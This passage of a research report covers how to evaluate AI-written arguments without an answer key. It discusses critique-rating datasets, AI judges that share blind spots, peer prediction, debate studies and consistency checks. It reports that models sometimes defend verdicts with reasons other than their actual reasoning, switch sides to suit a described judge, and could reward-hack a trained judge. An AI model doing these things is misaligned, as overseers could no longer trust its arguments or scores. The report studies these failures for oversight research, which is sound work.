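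The conclusion may be true even when an examiner finds a contradiction. De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026) argue in *Higher-Order Evidence and Legal Cross-Examination* that the main goal of questioning a witness in court is to defeat the testimony with higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how credible the testimony is. If a witness contradicts himself about the street lighting, the court has less reason to believe that he saw the defendant, but the defendant may well have been there.

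### Scoring a defence when nobody knows the answer

GPT-3 is long obsolete, and trivia questions have answers. In September 2026, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, applied structured questioning to 200 moral dilemmas chosen because no option was clearly right. They tested nine models in four steps:

1. The model gives a verdict. The researchers record both its reasoning before the verdict and the justification it presents with it.
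2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the type of argument, such as an argument from consequences or from analogy, and adapts the standard critical questions for that type to the dilemma.
3. The model answers the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 separately score whether the claims are reasonable to believe, whether they bear on the conclusion and whether together they give enough reason for it.

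Because the questions depend on the type of argument, a utilitarian and an opponent of utilitarianism face different challenges and can both score well. For example, if the author of the successor theory compared trusting a successor to trusting a qualified surgeon, the examiner would ask whether the two cases differ in some way that matters. (One difference is that other people can see whether a surgeon's patients recover.)

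The two judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed in 89.6 per cent of cases on whether a defence had failed at least one criterion, and a person resolved the rest. Overall, 18.2 per cent of the scores recorded a failure, with rates ranging from 1.0 per cent for GPT-5.4's defences to 54.8 per cent for Claude's. Each judge also marked its own defences, but GPT-5.4 failed Claude's about as often as Claude did, so Claude's high failure rate was not just a result of how it marked itself.

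Claims were nearly always relevant and usually reasonable. Most failures came from giving too little support for the conclusion. The defences with the weakest grounds also hedged more, using words such as "might", "could" and "perhaps" about 1.3 times per hundred words, compared with 0.9 in the others. A model that says "some designs might meet this condition and still not deserve trust" may be avoiding a difficulty or making an accurate concession, and Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't show which. An evaluator who relied on the scores would tend to favour authors who never concede anything.

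The models rarely contradicted outright or abandoned their original arguments (2.1 per cent of scores). But they could see their earlier text when they answered, so they could make their answers fit it. Isolated copies might have disagreed more often.

Comparing a model's reasoning with its justification is more useful for catching improvised arguments. Among the eight models with readable reasoning, the type of argument differed between the two on 20 to 42 per cent of dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences made up about 8 per cent of the reasoning but 16 per cent of the justifications. A model may therefore reach its verdict for one reason and defend it with another. Some of these differences could be labelling errors, since only one model classified the arguments. Evaluators may also lack access to the full reasoning. GPT-5.4's was encrypted, and the researchers had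 only the providers' summaries for Claude and Gemini.

The study included no arguments that had been independently established as unsound, so it does not show how often an unsound argument would survive the questions. Henselmans and colleagues do show that a model can usually defend whatever verdict it reaches. If two models defended opposite verdicts equally well, their scores would not help the evaluator choose between them.

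### Three examiners with the same blind spot

Several examiners should catch more flaws than one, but how many more depends on whether they miss the same ones. If three examiners each miss 30 per cent of flaws and their errors are independent, only 0.3³ = 2.7 per cent of flaws will get past all three.

Now suppose that 20 per cent of flaws are invisible to all of them, and each examiner independently misses 12.5 per cent of the rest. Each still misses 20 + 0.125 × 80 = 30 per cent in total. But all three together miss

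20% + 80% × 0.125³ ≈ 20.2%.

The table compares the two cases using this report's own calculations. Its last two rows assume that half of all theories contain a flaw and that examiners never report a flaw that isn't there.

| | Independent errors | 20% of flaws invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| One examiner misses a flaw | 30% | 30% |
| Three examiners all miss it | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| Ten examiners all miss it | 0.0006% | 20.0% |
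| Chance that a theory is flawed after one finds nothing | 23% | 23% |
| Chance that a theory is flawed after three find nothing | 2.6% | 17% |

Each examiner misses 30 per cent in both columns, so testing them one at a time would not reveal which column applies. The evaluator has to check how much their findings overlap. Ecologists do something similar to estimate the size of an animal population. They mark the animals they catch, then count how many marked animals turn up in a later catch. If examiner A finds 70 flaws, examiner B finds 70 and 61 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 70 × 70 / 61, or about 80.

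With 100 flaws in the texts, the second column predicts roughly these counts. The estimate therefore misses the 20 flaws that neither examiner could see. Planting known flaws in a text would help only if they resembled the ones the examiners cannot see, which is hard to arrange when nobody has noticed that kind of flaw.

### How often models share mistakes

Models share many of their mistakes, at least on questions with an answer key. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard with more answer options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

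More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. The study's regression on the 71-model set predicts that two models of average accuracy would give the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, rising to about 74 per cent (own arithmetic from the published coefficients) if each were one standard deviation more accurate. Having the same developer added only about 2 points, so an evaluator gains little independence just by choosing an examiner from a different developer.

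Some of this agreement may come from the test rather than from similarities between the models. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and would attract people as well. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and the study will count that answer as a shared mistake. These cases could exaggerate the trend among the most accurate models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for accuracy:

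κ = (a − e) / (1 − e).

Here a is how often two models agree, and e is how often they would agree if their accuracies were unchanged but their answers were otherwise independent. If two models are each right 80 per cent of the time on questions with four options, e is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 0.65. If they actually agree 80 per cent of the time, κ is about 0.42. The full measure uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. Across 130 models, κ between models from different developers increased with accuracy.

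Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key. The markers favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own. One large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51 per cent against 41. The preference remained after they controlled for accuracy. An AI examiner may therefore be most lenient towards arguments from models that make similar mistakes to its own.

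Judging a conceptual argument is more like judging the quality of a text than like answering a multiple-choice question. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) had models rate essays, dialogues and chatbot replies against written criteria, and compared their ratings with people's. Two of the models, Jev and Decider, are "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted rating but write no reasoning. One might expect models built so differently from LLMs to make different mistakes.

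To test this, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 most confident mistakes that each decision model made on each of seven sets of texts, and checked how three ordinary language models rated the same items. Of the 252 ratings on Jev's mistakes, 242 (96.0 per cent) repeated the wrong rating, compared with about 50 per cent expected if errors were independent. For Decider's mistakes, the figure was 86.5 per cent, compared with an expected 48 per cent. With more expensive models from the same three developers, the figures were 94.8 per cent for Jev's mistakes and 79.8 per cent for Decider's.

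Some of the model ratings counted as mistakes may have been defensible. Several people had rated the items behind 72 of Jev's 84 confident mistakes, and they disagreed among themselves on 62 of those 72. However, the models agreed with each other more than with the human ratings on all seven sets. They may have shared an error, or they may only have read the criteria differently from the human raters.

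An evaluator of the successor theory would face the same ambiguity without any human ratings. She could measure how often the examiners agree, but she couldn't calculate κ, because e depends on how often each examiner is right. Their agreement might come from shared insight or a shared mistake. In the jury experiments by Carro and colleagues, diverse panels did better than copies of one model. That is a reason to mix examiners, but the measurements above suggest that choosing them from different developers is not enough.

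### Rewarding answers that match other answers

Peer prediction rewards a respondent according to how well its answers predict the answers of others, which doesn't require knowing the truth. Rewarding agreement alone would encourage everyone to give the same answer every time, so the scoring has to correct for this.

Suppose two models separately report whether each of many arguments contains a flaw. One scoring rule is how often their reports on the same argument agree, minus how often their reports on different arguments agree. Two models that always report "no flaw" agree every time in both comparisons, so they score zero. If half the arguments are flawed and each model is independently right 80 per cent of the time, they agree on the same argument 68 per cent of the time and on different arguments 50 per cent of the time, which gives a score of 0.18 (own arithmetic).

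If one model is honest, the other does best by being honest too. But suppose both report "flaw" whenever an argument avoids technical language, and half of the arguments do. They then always agree when they judge the same argument and score 0.5, nearly three times as much as they would for honest reports. Besides separate conversations, the method therefore needs the models to agree mainly because their answers track the truth, and not because they have settled on an easier signal that they all recognise.

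Both assumptions are doubtful for conceptual questions. Models trained on the same philosophical literature will recognise the same standard objections, so they can safely agree by reporting those. A model that reports a real flaw the others miss would lose points, even though the evaluator needs that report most. The scoring could still help identify a lazy or random examiner, provided that some of the others are informative.

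If the successor theory's author has been changing the meaning of "trust" or inventing justifications as it goes along, questioning isolated copies has a good chance of exposing this. It would expose nothing if the author had one clear definition and every model accepted the same false premise about it, because the answers would all agree and the transcript would look like that of a sound theory. Physicists questioned separately in 1880 would probably have given consistent, detailed accounts of the luminiferous aether, which does not exist.

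## Expert ratings of arguments on contested questions

If every model accepts the same false premise, someone has to evaluate the premise. Cooper and colleagues tested how well people and language models judge arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. They had specialists rate critiques of arguments, then measured how closely the specialists agreed with each other and how closely models agreed with the specialists. Unlike hidden-answer experiments, their study covers contested questions. These questions have no answer key, so researchers can only compare the ratings with other ratings.

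The project depends on Cooper and colleagues' thesis that an argument in context is easier to judge than the conclusion it supports. They add that judging one aspect of an argument is sometimes easier than judging the whole. For example, they think the problem of infinite utility is harder to dispute than the objection that utilitarianism conflicts with our intuitions about cases like the trolley problem, where someone can save several people by letting a trolley kill one. But they think the conflict with intuition is more central to the theory.

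### Scoring a critique

Each item in their dataset, LMCA, pairs a "position", which can be a single sentence or a long essay, with a critique that tries to refute it. Raters give the critique seven scores between 0 and 1:

- **Centrality**: how much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength**: how far the critique refutes those claims.
- **Correctness**: how much of what the critique says is true.
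- **Clarity**: how precisely a careful reader can work out what it means.
- **Dead weight**: how much of the text contributes nothing to the argument.
- **Single issue**: whether it keeps to one objection.
- **Overall**: how good it is, all things considered.

The overall score starts from the product of centrality and strength. If centrality is c and strength is s, a reader who fully accepted the position should have a confidence of 1 − c × s in it after reading the critique. Suppose the position is that Z is 75 per cent likely because it follows from either X or Y, which are independent and each 50 per cent likely. Refuting X would reduce the probability of Z to 50 per cent, a fall of one third, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 1/3.

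Raters often differ in how they divide credit between centrality and strength. One position is that approval voting, where people can vote for as many candidates as they like, is good because it lets them express their preferences honestly without voting strategically. The critique describes a voter who likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If she is confident that C will lose but fears that B might beat A, she should vote only for A, which is a strategic choice. Four raters gave this critique strength scores from 0.55 to 0.94, but the product of strength and centrality ranged only from 0.21 to 0.34 (own arithmetic), and the overall scores from 0.27 to 0.35. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare raters on the product rather than on either factor alone.

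Some of the rubric's rules are open to dispute. Appeals to authority have no strength, so a critique that says only that most philosophers reject dualism scores 0. A critique gets little credit for a "priced in" point, meaning one that anyone who held the position would already know. If a position is ambiguous, raters give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. This protects authors from uncharitable critics, but it also makes vague positions harder to criticise. If the successor theory used "trust" in two senses, a critique that refuted it in only one might score very low, so a critic would do better to point out the ambiguity.

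The scores also apply only to the critiques, not to the position being critiqued. If every available critique of the successor theory scored near 0, the evaluator would know that those critiques had failed, but the theory might still have a fault that none of them mentioned.

### Two critiques of one argument

One position in the dataset is the argument that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline because Aunt Dahlia believes he morally ought to and all her beliefs are true. One critique is that the first premise, about what she believes, already contains an "ought". Another is that the second premise is a moral claim in disguise.

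Three experts rated both critiques, and Claude Opus 4 rated the critique of the first premise.

| Score | First premise: experts | First premise: Claude Opus 4 | Second premise: experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.90, 1.00, 1.00 |
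| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

The critique of the first premise fails because that premise only reports a belief. Someone who says his neighbour thinks everyone ought to fast has not claimed that anyone ought to. Claude Opus 4 described the premise as "grammatically descriptive", but concluded that the content of the belief introduced a moral claim, and called this a well-known fallacy. Cooper and colleagues describe the error as one of the model's largest on the dataset but fairly typical in kind, since the model reached a wrong verdict after little reasoning. Giving models examples of rated critiques makes them reason more thoroughly and prevents some of these errors.

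Both critiques conclude that the argument does not get from "is" to "ought", but experts gave them almost opposite scores. The experts therefore cannot have looked only at the conclusions, which supports the thesis that people can judge an argument separately from its conclusion. However, this case is easy because anyone who works through the two premises can see which critique is right. The thesis needs to hold for disputes that nobody can settle this way.

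### How closely the raters agreed

Cooper and colleagues tested how closely raters agreed on 52 critiques of 19 positions, chosen at random. Four people rated all 52, a fifth rated the first 43, and a sixth rated the first 23, all without seeing each other's ratings. The raters then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings, and some further time in writing, discussing their disagreements and revising their scores. They were instructed to change a score only in response to a consideration about the argument itself, not just because others disagreed.

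The researchers measured the distance between two sets of scores mainly with this formula, where Δ is the difference between the two raters:

0.5·|Δ overall| + 0.2·|Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1·|Δ correctness| + 0.1·|Δ clarity| + 0.05·|Δ dead weight| + 0.05·|Δ single issue|

If a critique is too unclear to follow, this measure counts only the clarity and overall scores. By my calculation, Claude Opus 4's rating of the failed critique of Aunt Dahlia was about 0.73 away from the rating by Emery Cooper, the dataset's main rater.

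The table shows the average distance from the panel's final average rating. The ranges run from the closest rater to the most distant.

| | All 52 critiques | Critiques that all six people rated |
|---|---|---|
| First ratings, before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.064 to 0.149 |
| Final ratings, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 | 0.044 to 0.065 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 | 0.153 |

GPT-5, the best model at the time, was further from the panel's average final scores than any of the human raters, even using the scores they gave before talking to each other. The comparison slightly favours the raters, because each one's final scores were part of that average. But raters also agreed more with each other than with GPT-5 on larger sets where they didn't have this advantage. On 209 critiques that both Cooper and a second rater scored, the second rater's scores differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139,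 compared with 0.208 for GPT-5's.

Most large disagreements arose because raters read the position or the critique differently, or had different views about how much detail a refutation needs. After discussion, the great majority of these disagreements shrank to a difference of at most 0.3 between any two raters, which is still noticeable on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case, the raters came to agree closely on the strength of a critique although they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was true. This is what the thesis predicts, though it is only one case.

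Three disagreements remained large after all the discussion. In one, the raters continued to find each other's interpretations implausible.

Another disagreement was about how compelling an intuition was. The position was that lack of money does not reduce people's freedom, only their ability to use it, because only active interference by others can make someone unfree. The critique used the example of a person born without legs and another whose government removed their legs just after birth. According to the critique, both live under the same constraint, so it is odd to say that only the second person is unfree to walk. One rater gave the critique an overall score of 0.35, and the others gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78.

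In the last case, the position was that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live, and that planners should not override it for the sake of equality. Overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The raters disagreed about whether someone who proposed such a policy must already have taken this right into account.

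Disagreements like these would be hard to avoid with the successor theory. A critic might describe a design that meets the theory's condition and say that trusting the design would be unreasonable. How much this objection counts against the theory would depend on how strongly readers shared the intuition and whether they thought the author had already accepted the implication.

### Whether agreement shows correctness

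Expert raters can agree and still be wrong. Under Goldman's condition, a second rater's agreement is evidence that the first rater is right only if the second is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

In the test, Cooper rechecked most of her own scores before seeing anyone else's, and her average distance from the panel's eventual view fell from 0.123 to 0.077. Pressure from colleagues can't explain this change. She did have ratings from language models, but she felt that rechecking her work helped much more. Some of the initial disagreement seems to have come from oversights that a careful rater can find alone.

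The agreement is also less impressive because four of the six raters co-wrote the dataset paper, and all six used a rubric that had already settled some disputable questions, such as how to treat ambiguity. People who reject those rules might agree with each other just as well on different scores. Cooper and colleagues say that conflicting intuitions caused much less disagreement than conflicting interpretations, but that other raters might have produced different results.

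The choice of critiques may also have made agreement easier. The average overall score in the dataset is only a little above 0.3, and raters can easily agree that a very weak critique is weak. The researchers also observe, based on their own ratings, that the long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong. Although the rating software hid each critique's source, they admit that it was often obvious whether a language model had written the text. They may be good critics, but their own ratings can't confirm this.

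Few outsiders can check the ratings. When the team announced the dataset in November 2025, in *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, it limited access mostly to people and organisations it knew or could easily assess. At that time, only a small minority of the items concerned AI safety or decision theory, the subjects closest to the successor theory.

The agreement means different things for different kinds of critique. In the Aunt Dahlia case, anyone who reads the argument can check the experts' reasons, so the number and background of the experts hardly matter. In the critique about freedom, a rater who finds the intuition compelling can offer little else to support it, so agreement could show that the intuition is reliable or only that these colleagues share it. Raters from rival schools of philosophy would be a better test because they would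 be less likely to share an intuition for reasons unrelated to its truth.

### How close models have come

By August 2026, the dataset had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Cooper had rated all but 16 of the critiques. At least 782 critiques, more than half, had a rating from only one person (own calculation). Researchers who use the dataset are therefore largely measuring whether a model agrees with Cooper.

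The same team now combines LMCA with two other tests in a single index, described in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). LMCA makes up 60 per cent of the score. ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, and DTBench, a set of decision theory questions, make up 20 per cent each. A score of 0 corresponds to random guessing and 100 to the highest possible score on all three.

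On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. (Anthropic, which makes Claude, collaborated on the index.) Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. The researchers estimate that the practical ceiling is about 91. They expect that a perfect judge would score only about 85 on LMCA because the human ratings are noisy, but about 100 on the other tests, and

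0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

This ceiling reflects how well the raters agree with each other, so a model that reached it would predict their judgements as well as possible, but it would not necessarily be right. A model that pointed out a flaw every rater had missed would lose points. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate from the trend so far that LMCA scores will begin to approach their ceiling around August 2027. After that, the dataset could no longer show whether newer models were judging arguments better than the raters.

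Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of the questions in DTBench correctly, so the benchmark has little room left to measure improvement. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, random guessing would get 40 per cent. DTBench has 407 questions with objectively correct answers about situations where an agent faces an accurate predictor of its behaviour or interacts with near copies of itself. Many are variants of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a large prize in a box only if it expects the player to leave a smaller prize behind. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reproduces a question about a woman who is about to play a version with transparent boxes and must decide whether to buy and wear a sleep mask.

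Another 130 questions ask about a model's attitudes, such as whether to leave the smaller prize behind in Newcomb's problem. These questions don't count towards the score because decision theorists still disagree about them. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on DTBench by working out what follows in a fully described case, even if it is bad at judging arguments about which decision theory is correct. The best models remain well below the estimated ceiling on LMCA, where that kind of judgement matters.

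An LMCA score is also a poor measure of how often a model accepts bad arguments. Epoch AI explains that the score is 100 times the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings. Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not whether one set is higher throughout. If experts give four critiques scores of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and a model gives them 0.70, 0.73, 0.85 and 1, the correlation is perfect even though the model gave 0.70 to a critique the experts considered worthless.

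Cooper and colleagues preferred measures that ignore this kind of error because they wanted to test whether models can tell good critiques from bad ones, which doesn't require knowing the average quality of critiques in the dataset. But an evaluator who must accept or reject a theory needs the scores themselves to be accurate. In 2025, only a few leading models had a lower mean squared error on the overall score than one would get by giving every critique the dataset's average score.

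### Whether more reasoning helps

Developers train "reasoning" models to write out long chains of thought before they answer. This has greatly improved the models' mathematics and programming, but in 2025 it did little for their judgement of critiques. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models, or of settings for the same model, with and without this extended thinking. They scored each on pairs of critiques of the same position. A model's error on a pair was zero if it ranked the critiques in the same order as the expert, the difference between the expert's two scores if it reversed them, and half that difference if it tied them. Random ratings had an average error of 0.173, compared with 0.080 for GPT-5, the best model.

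Thinking reduced the error in six pairs, increased it in three and left it unchanged in one. No change exceeded 0.015, and the differences were generally small compared with the statistical uncertainty. The researchers' best guess was that training on problems with checkable answers had not carried over to conceptual ones.

A later result looks more favourable to reasoning. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, published in August 2026, Claude Opus 4.8's error was 23 per cent lower when it reasoned first (0.050) than when it gave only a rating (0.065). For Qwen 3.6-27B, a smaller open model, the error fell from 0.108 to 0.100. This small evaluation compared reasoning with none at all, whereas the models in the 2025 comparison had instructions to think step by step even when extended thinking was off. The new figures therefore show that Opus 4.8 judges critiques better if it reasons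 about them, but not whether very long reasoning improves on a short analysis. The index doesn't test this either, because the team runs every model at its maximum effort.

### A judge trained on the ratings

The same researchers used the expert ratings to train Qwen 3.6-27B as a judge. The model reads a position and a critique and predicts a digit from 0 to 9 without writing any reasoning. Its rating is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. The researchers rewarded it for putting most of its probability near the expert's rating. If they had trained it only to get the average right, it could have matched an expert rating of 0.5 by splitting its probability equally between the lowest and highest digits.

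They repeated the training five times, each time splitting the dataset differently into training and test items. The trained judge improved every time, closing about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8.

Most of the improvement came from recognising weak critiques. The table covers critiques in one test set that the human expert rated 0.1 or lower.

| Author of the worthless critique | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or more before training | Scored 0.9 or more after training |
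|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Before training, the model gave a typical worthless critique a good score, and it gave nearly perfect scores to almost a third of those written by language models. A critique is an argument, so each of these scores is a false acceptance of an unsound argument. In practice, such a score could lead to a false rejection, since an evaluator who trusts a bad critique may reject a sound theory. After training, the model gave no such scores, although with 58 critiques the true rate could be as high as 5 per cent (own arithmetic). Training did more than make the model harsher, because lowering every score would have left its ranking error the same.

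Model-written critiques may have scored higher because the untrained judge mistook fluent, confident prose for good reasoning. Alternatively, the dataset may contain unusually deceptive examples, because Cooper and colleagues chose some of the model-written critiques because earlier AI judges had disagreed about them or wrongly rated them highly.

To test whether the improvement depended on wording, the researchers had the critiques rewritten, and the trained judge kept its advantage. Even before training, the model had given rewritten critiques almost the same scores as the originals, so its mistakes can't have depended much on exact wording. Results were less clear for Mandarin translations, where the trained judge did worse than the untrained one on two of the five test sets. Longer training seemed to help, reducing the error on one test set from 0.111 to 0.053 in English and from 0.098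 to 0.055 in Mandarin.

The researchers acknowledge that the judge could still rely on features that survive rewriting and translation. Critiques by language models are disproportionately weak in this dataset, and the experts' own long critiques are almost always strong. A judge could therefore do well by recognising the kind of objection that language models tend to make, such as a generic complaint that the position ignores complexities. It would correctly reject the next such complaint, but it might also reject a model's sound and original objection, or approve a bad objection that resembled the experts' work.

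The researchers hope eventually to use such a judge as a source of reward to train models to produce better conceptual arguments. They expect reward hacking to be a major challenge, because models can probably exploit a judge's weaknesses in many ways without reasoning any better. Nobody wrote the 58 worthless critiques to fool the trained judge, but training a model to get high scores would favor texts that fool it. Without known correct answers, the only way to notice such texts would be to have experts keep rating new samples. Each rating takes five to fifteen minutes for a short critique and sometimes more than half an hour.

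### Arguing for and against one's own view

A rating assesses a single argument, but an evaluator might also want to know whether the model that wrote it would defend the opposite view equally well. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) examined this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using questions with no agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas.

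They first asked four models about 300 questions, five times each, and took a model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any for which a model's answer changed, leaving 145. The four models debated these in pairs, with three turns of about 200 words each, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner. In the format where both debaters speak at once, each model argued for both sides of every question.

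All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim behind debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim holds on contested questions, it would help evaluators.

However, the models may have won these debates because the judge already agreed with them. In every scenario where keeping a promise meant breaking the law, all the debaters preferred to obey the law. The judge was also a language model and may well have shared this preference, in which case it would have favoured the side the debaters believed, whatever they said. Its verdicts were consistent with this. When debaters spoke at once, it judged each question 24 times, with different debaters and with the sides swapped, and chose the same answer in 84.5 per cent of those verdicts on average. The researchers infer that its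 prior beliefs had a substantial influence. When debaters took turns, it also favoured whoever spoke second in five of the six pairings.

Before some debates, Carro and colleagues described to the model a judge whose outlook conflicted with its belief, then asked it to choose a side to defend. Models often switched to the side the judge would prefer, but rarely switched without such a description. An AI that wrote a theory about justified trust may similarly have chosen its thesis to suit its readers.

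The researchers then compared the quality of individual arguments. They gave GPT-5-chat two arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against it, without saying which was which. For all four models, GPT-5-chat tended to rate the argument against the belief as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more.

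Carro and colleagues suggest that this may resemble human lying, which takes more effort and often produces more elaborate stories, though they doubt how far the comparison applies to AI. A simpler possibility is that a model defending an unpopular answer has more to explain, so it spells out its reasons and examples more fully.

Neither explanation makes the arguments more likely to be sound. GPT-5-chat judged relevance, clarity, evidence and style of attack, but not whether the argument succeeded. The failed critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument would do well on such a test. All three experts gave it full marks for clarity, keeping to one issue and attacking a central claim, but none gave it more than 0.1 for strength.

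## Checks of consistency and of consequences

Every rating of an argument depends on someone's opinion of it. A consistency check can reveal an error even if the evaluator has no opinion on the subject, because when two answers cannot both be right, at least one is wrong.

### A pair of bets

Suppose an evaluator asks the model that wrote the successor theory for two probabilities, in separate conversations. The first is the probability that the theory's condition is sufficient for justified trust (A). The second is the probability that it is both sufficient and necessary (A and B). The model answers 0.30 and 0.40. But A is true whenever A and B are both true, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first.

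A bettor could profit from these answers if the model used each probability as its price for buying or selling a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. The bettor buys a ticket on A from the model for 0.30 and sells the model a ticket on "A and B" for 0.40. The bettor is now 0.10 ahead and can't end up with less, whichever statements turn out to be true.

| What is true | Bettor collects on A | Bettor pays on "A and B" | Total profit |
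|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| A but not B | 1 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Not A | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

Nobody will ever settle a bet about justified trust, but the evaluator doesn't need to know which possibility is real, because the table covers them all. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which proposes evaluating models this way when no answer key exists, relies on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities is safe from Dutch books if and only if a single probability measure fits them all.

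The model could restore consistency by raising the first answer to 0.40 or by lowering the second to 0.30. Raising the first would make the theory look better, while lowering the second would leave its standing unchanged, and the consistency check gives no reason to prefer either change.

The table lists the most common constraints.

| Constraint | What must hold | Answers that violate it |
|---|---|---|
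| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.5 and 0.7 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.5 and 0.6 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is no more than P(A) or P(B), and no less than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.9 and 0.8 separately, 0.6 together |
| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Transitive preference | Anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z | x over y, y over z, z over x |

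*JevBench* (2026), a set of coherence tests for models that report probabilities, extends the conjunction rule to any number of statements. The probability that all n statements are true can't exceed the smallest individual probability or fall below the sum of the probabilities minus (n − 1). These limits are very loose for long arguments. If a model gives each of 20 necessary steps a probability of 0.95, it can give the whole argument any probability from 0 to 0.95 and still be consistent. If the steps were independent, the probability would be 0.36. At 0.99 per step, the probability of the whole argument must be at least 0.80 (own arithmetic).

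An evaluator can make the test stricter by asking for the probability of each step given that all the earlier ones are true. These conditional probabilities must multiply to the probability of the whole argument. If the model gives 0.95 for each of 20 steps, the product is about 0.36, so a claim of 0.9 for the whole argument would be inconsistent.

Checking preferences for consistency takes more care, because a model may not always make the same choice when asked the same question. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asks models which of two moral violations is worse, using seven principles, and looks for a single ranking that fits the choices. A looser test requires the model to follow the ranking at least half of the time on every pair, and a stricter one at least 90 per cent of the time. A model that chooses at random passes the looser test, but one that picks x over y,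 y over z and z over x, each 60 per cent of the time, fails both.

The constraints on probabilities are theorems, but the constraints on preferences are claims about what rationality requires, and some of these claims are doubtful. One example is the claim that removing an option from a menu should not change how someone chooses among the rest. *JevBench* notes that this is only an assumption about preferences, and it is known to fail when options are very similar or when one of them is a decoy.

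### From chess engines to philosophy

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied the idea to systems that people cannot grade. Its main example was Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human and scores positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. Across 200,000 such positions, Leela's score changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6 per cent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. In a position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent, then at zero after the move it had recommended.

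A beginner can see that a rotated board is the same position, so someone with almost no expertise can catch an error by a player that no human can beat. This makes consistency checks very attractive for evaluating conceptual arguments. But Leela was still the stronger player, so a person who ignored all its advice because of these errors would usually have chosen worse moves.

How an evaluator searches for failures also matters. When Fluri and colleagues used an algorithm that generated new positions from those with the largest discrepancies, they found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling did. Letting the engine search eight times as much made failures only three to seven times rarer.

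The researchers also tested language models. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 violated the negation rule by more than 0.2 on 10.9 per cent of forecasting questions, and a rule relating conditional probabilities on 58.8 per cent. In 78 of 1,560 cases, GPT-3.5 refused a suspect bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. Both models are now obsolete, but GPT-4's higher failure rate on the harder rule was a useful early sign that better models might still fail more demanding checks.

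Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked whether consistency has anything to do with accuracy. They first needed a common unit for violations of different rules, and used the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecaster. In their version, the forecaster acts as a market maker whose prices move as people trade, which limits the profit. If it gives probability p to an event and q to the event not happening, the guaranteed profit is

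−2 log[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

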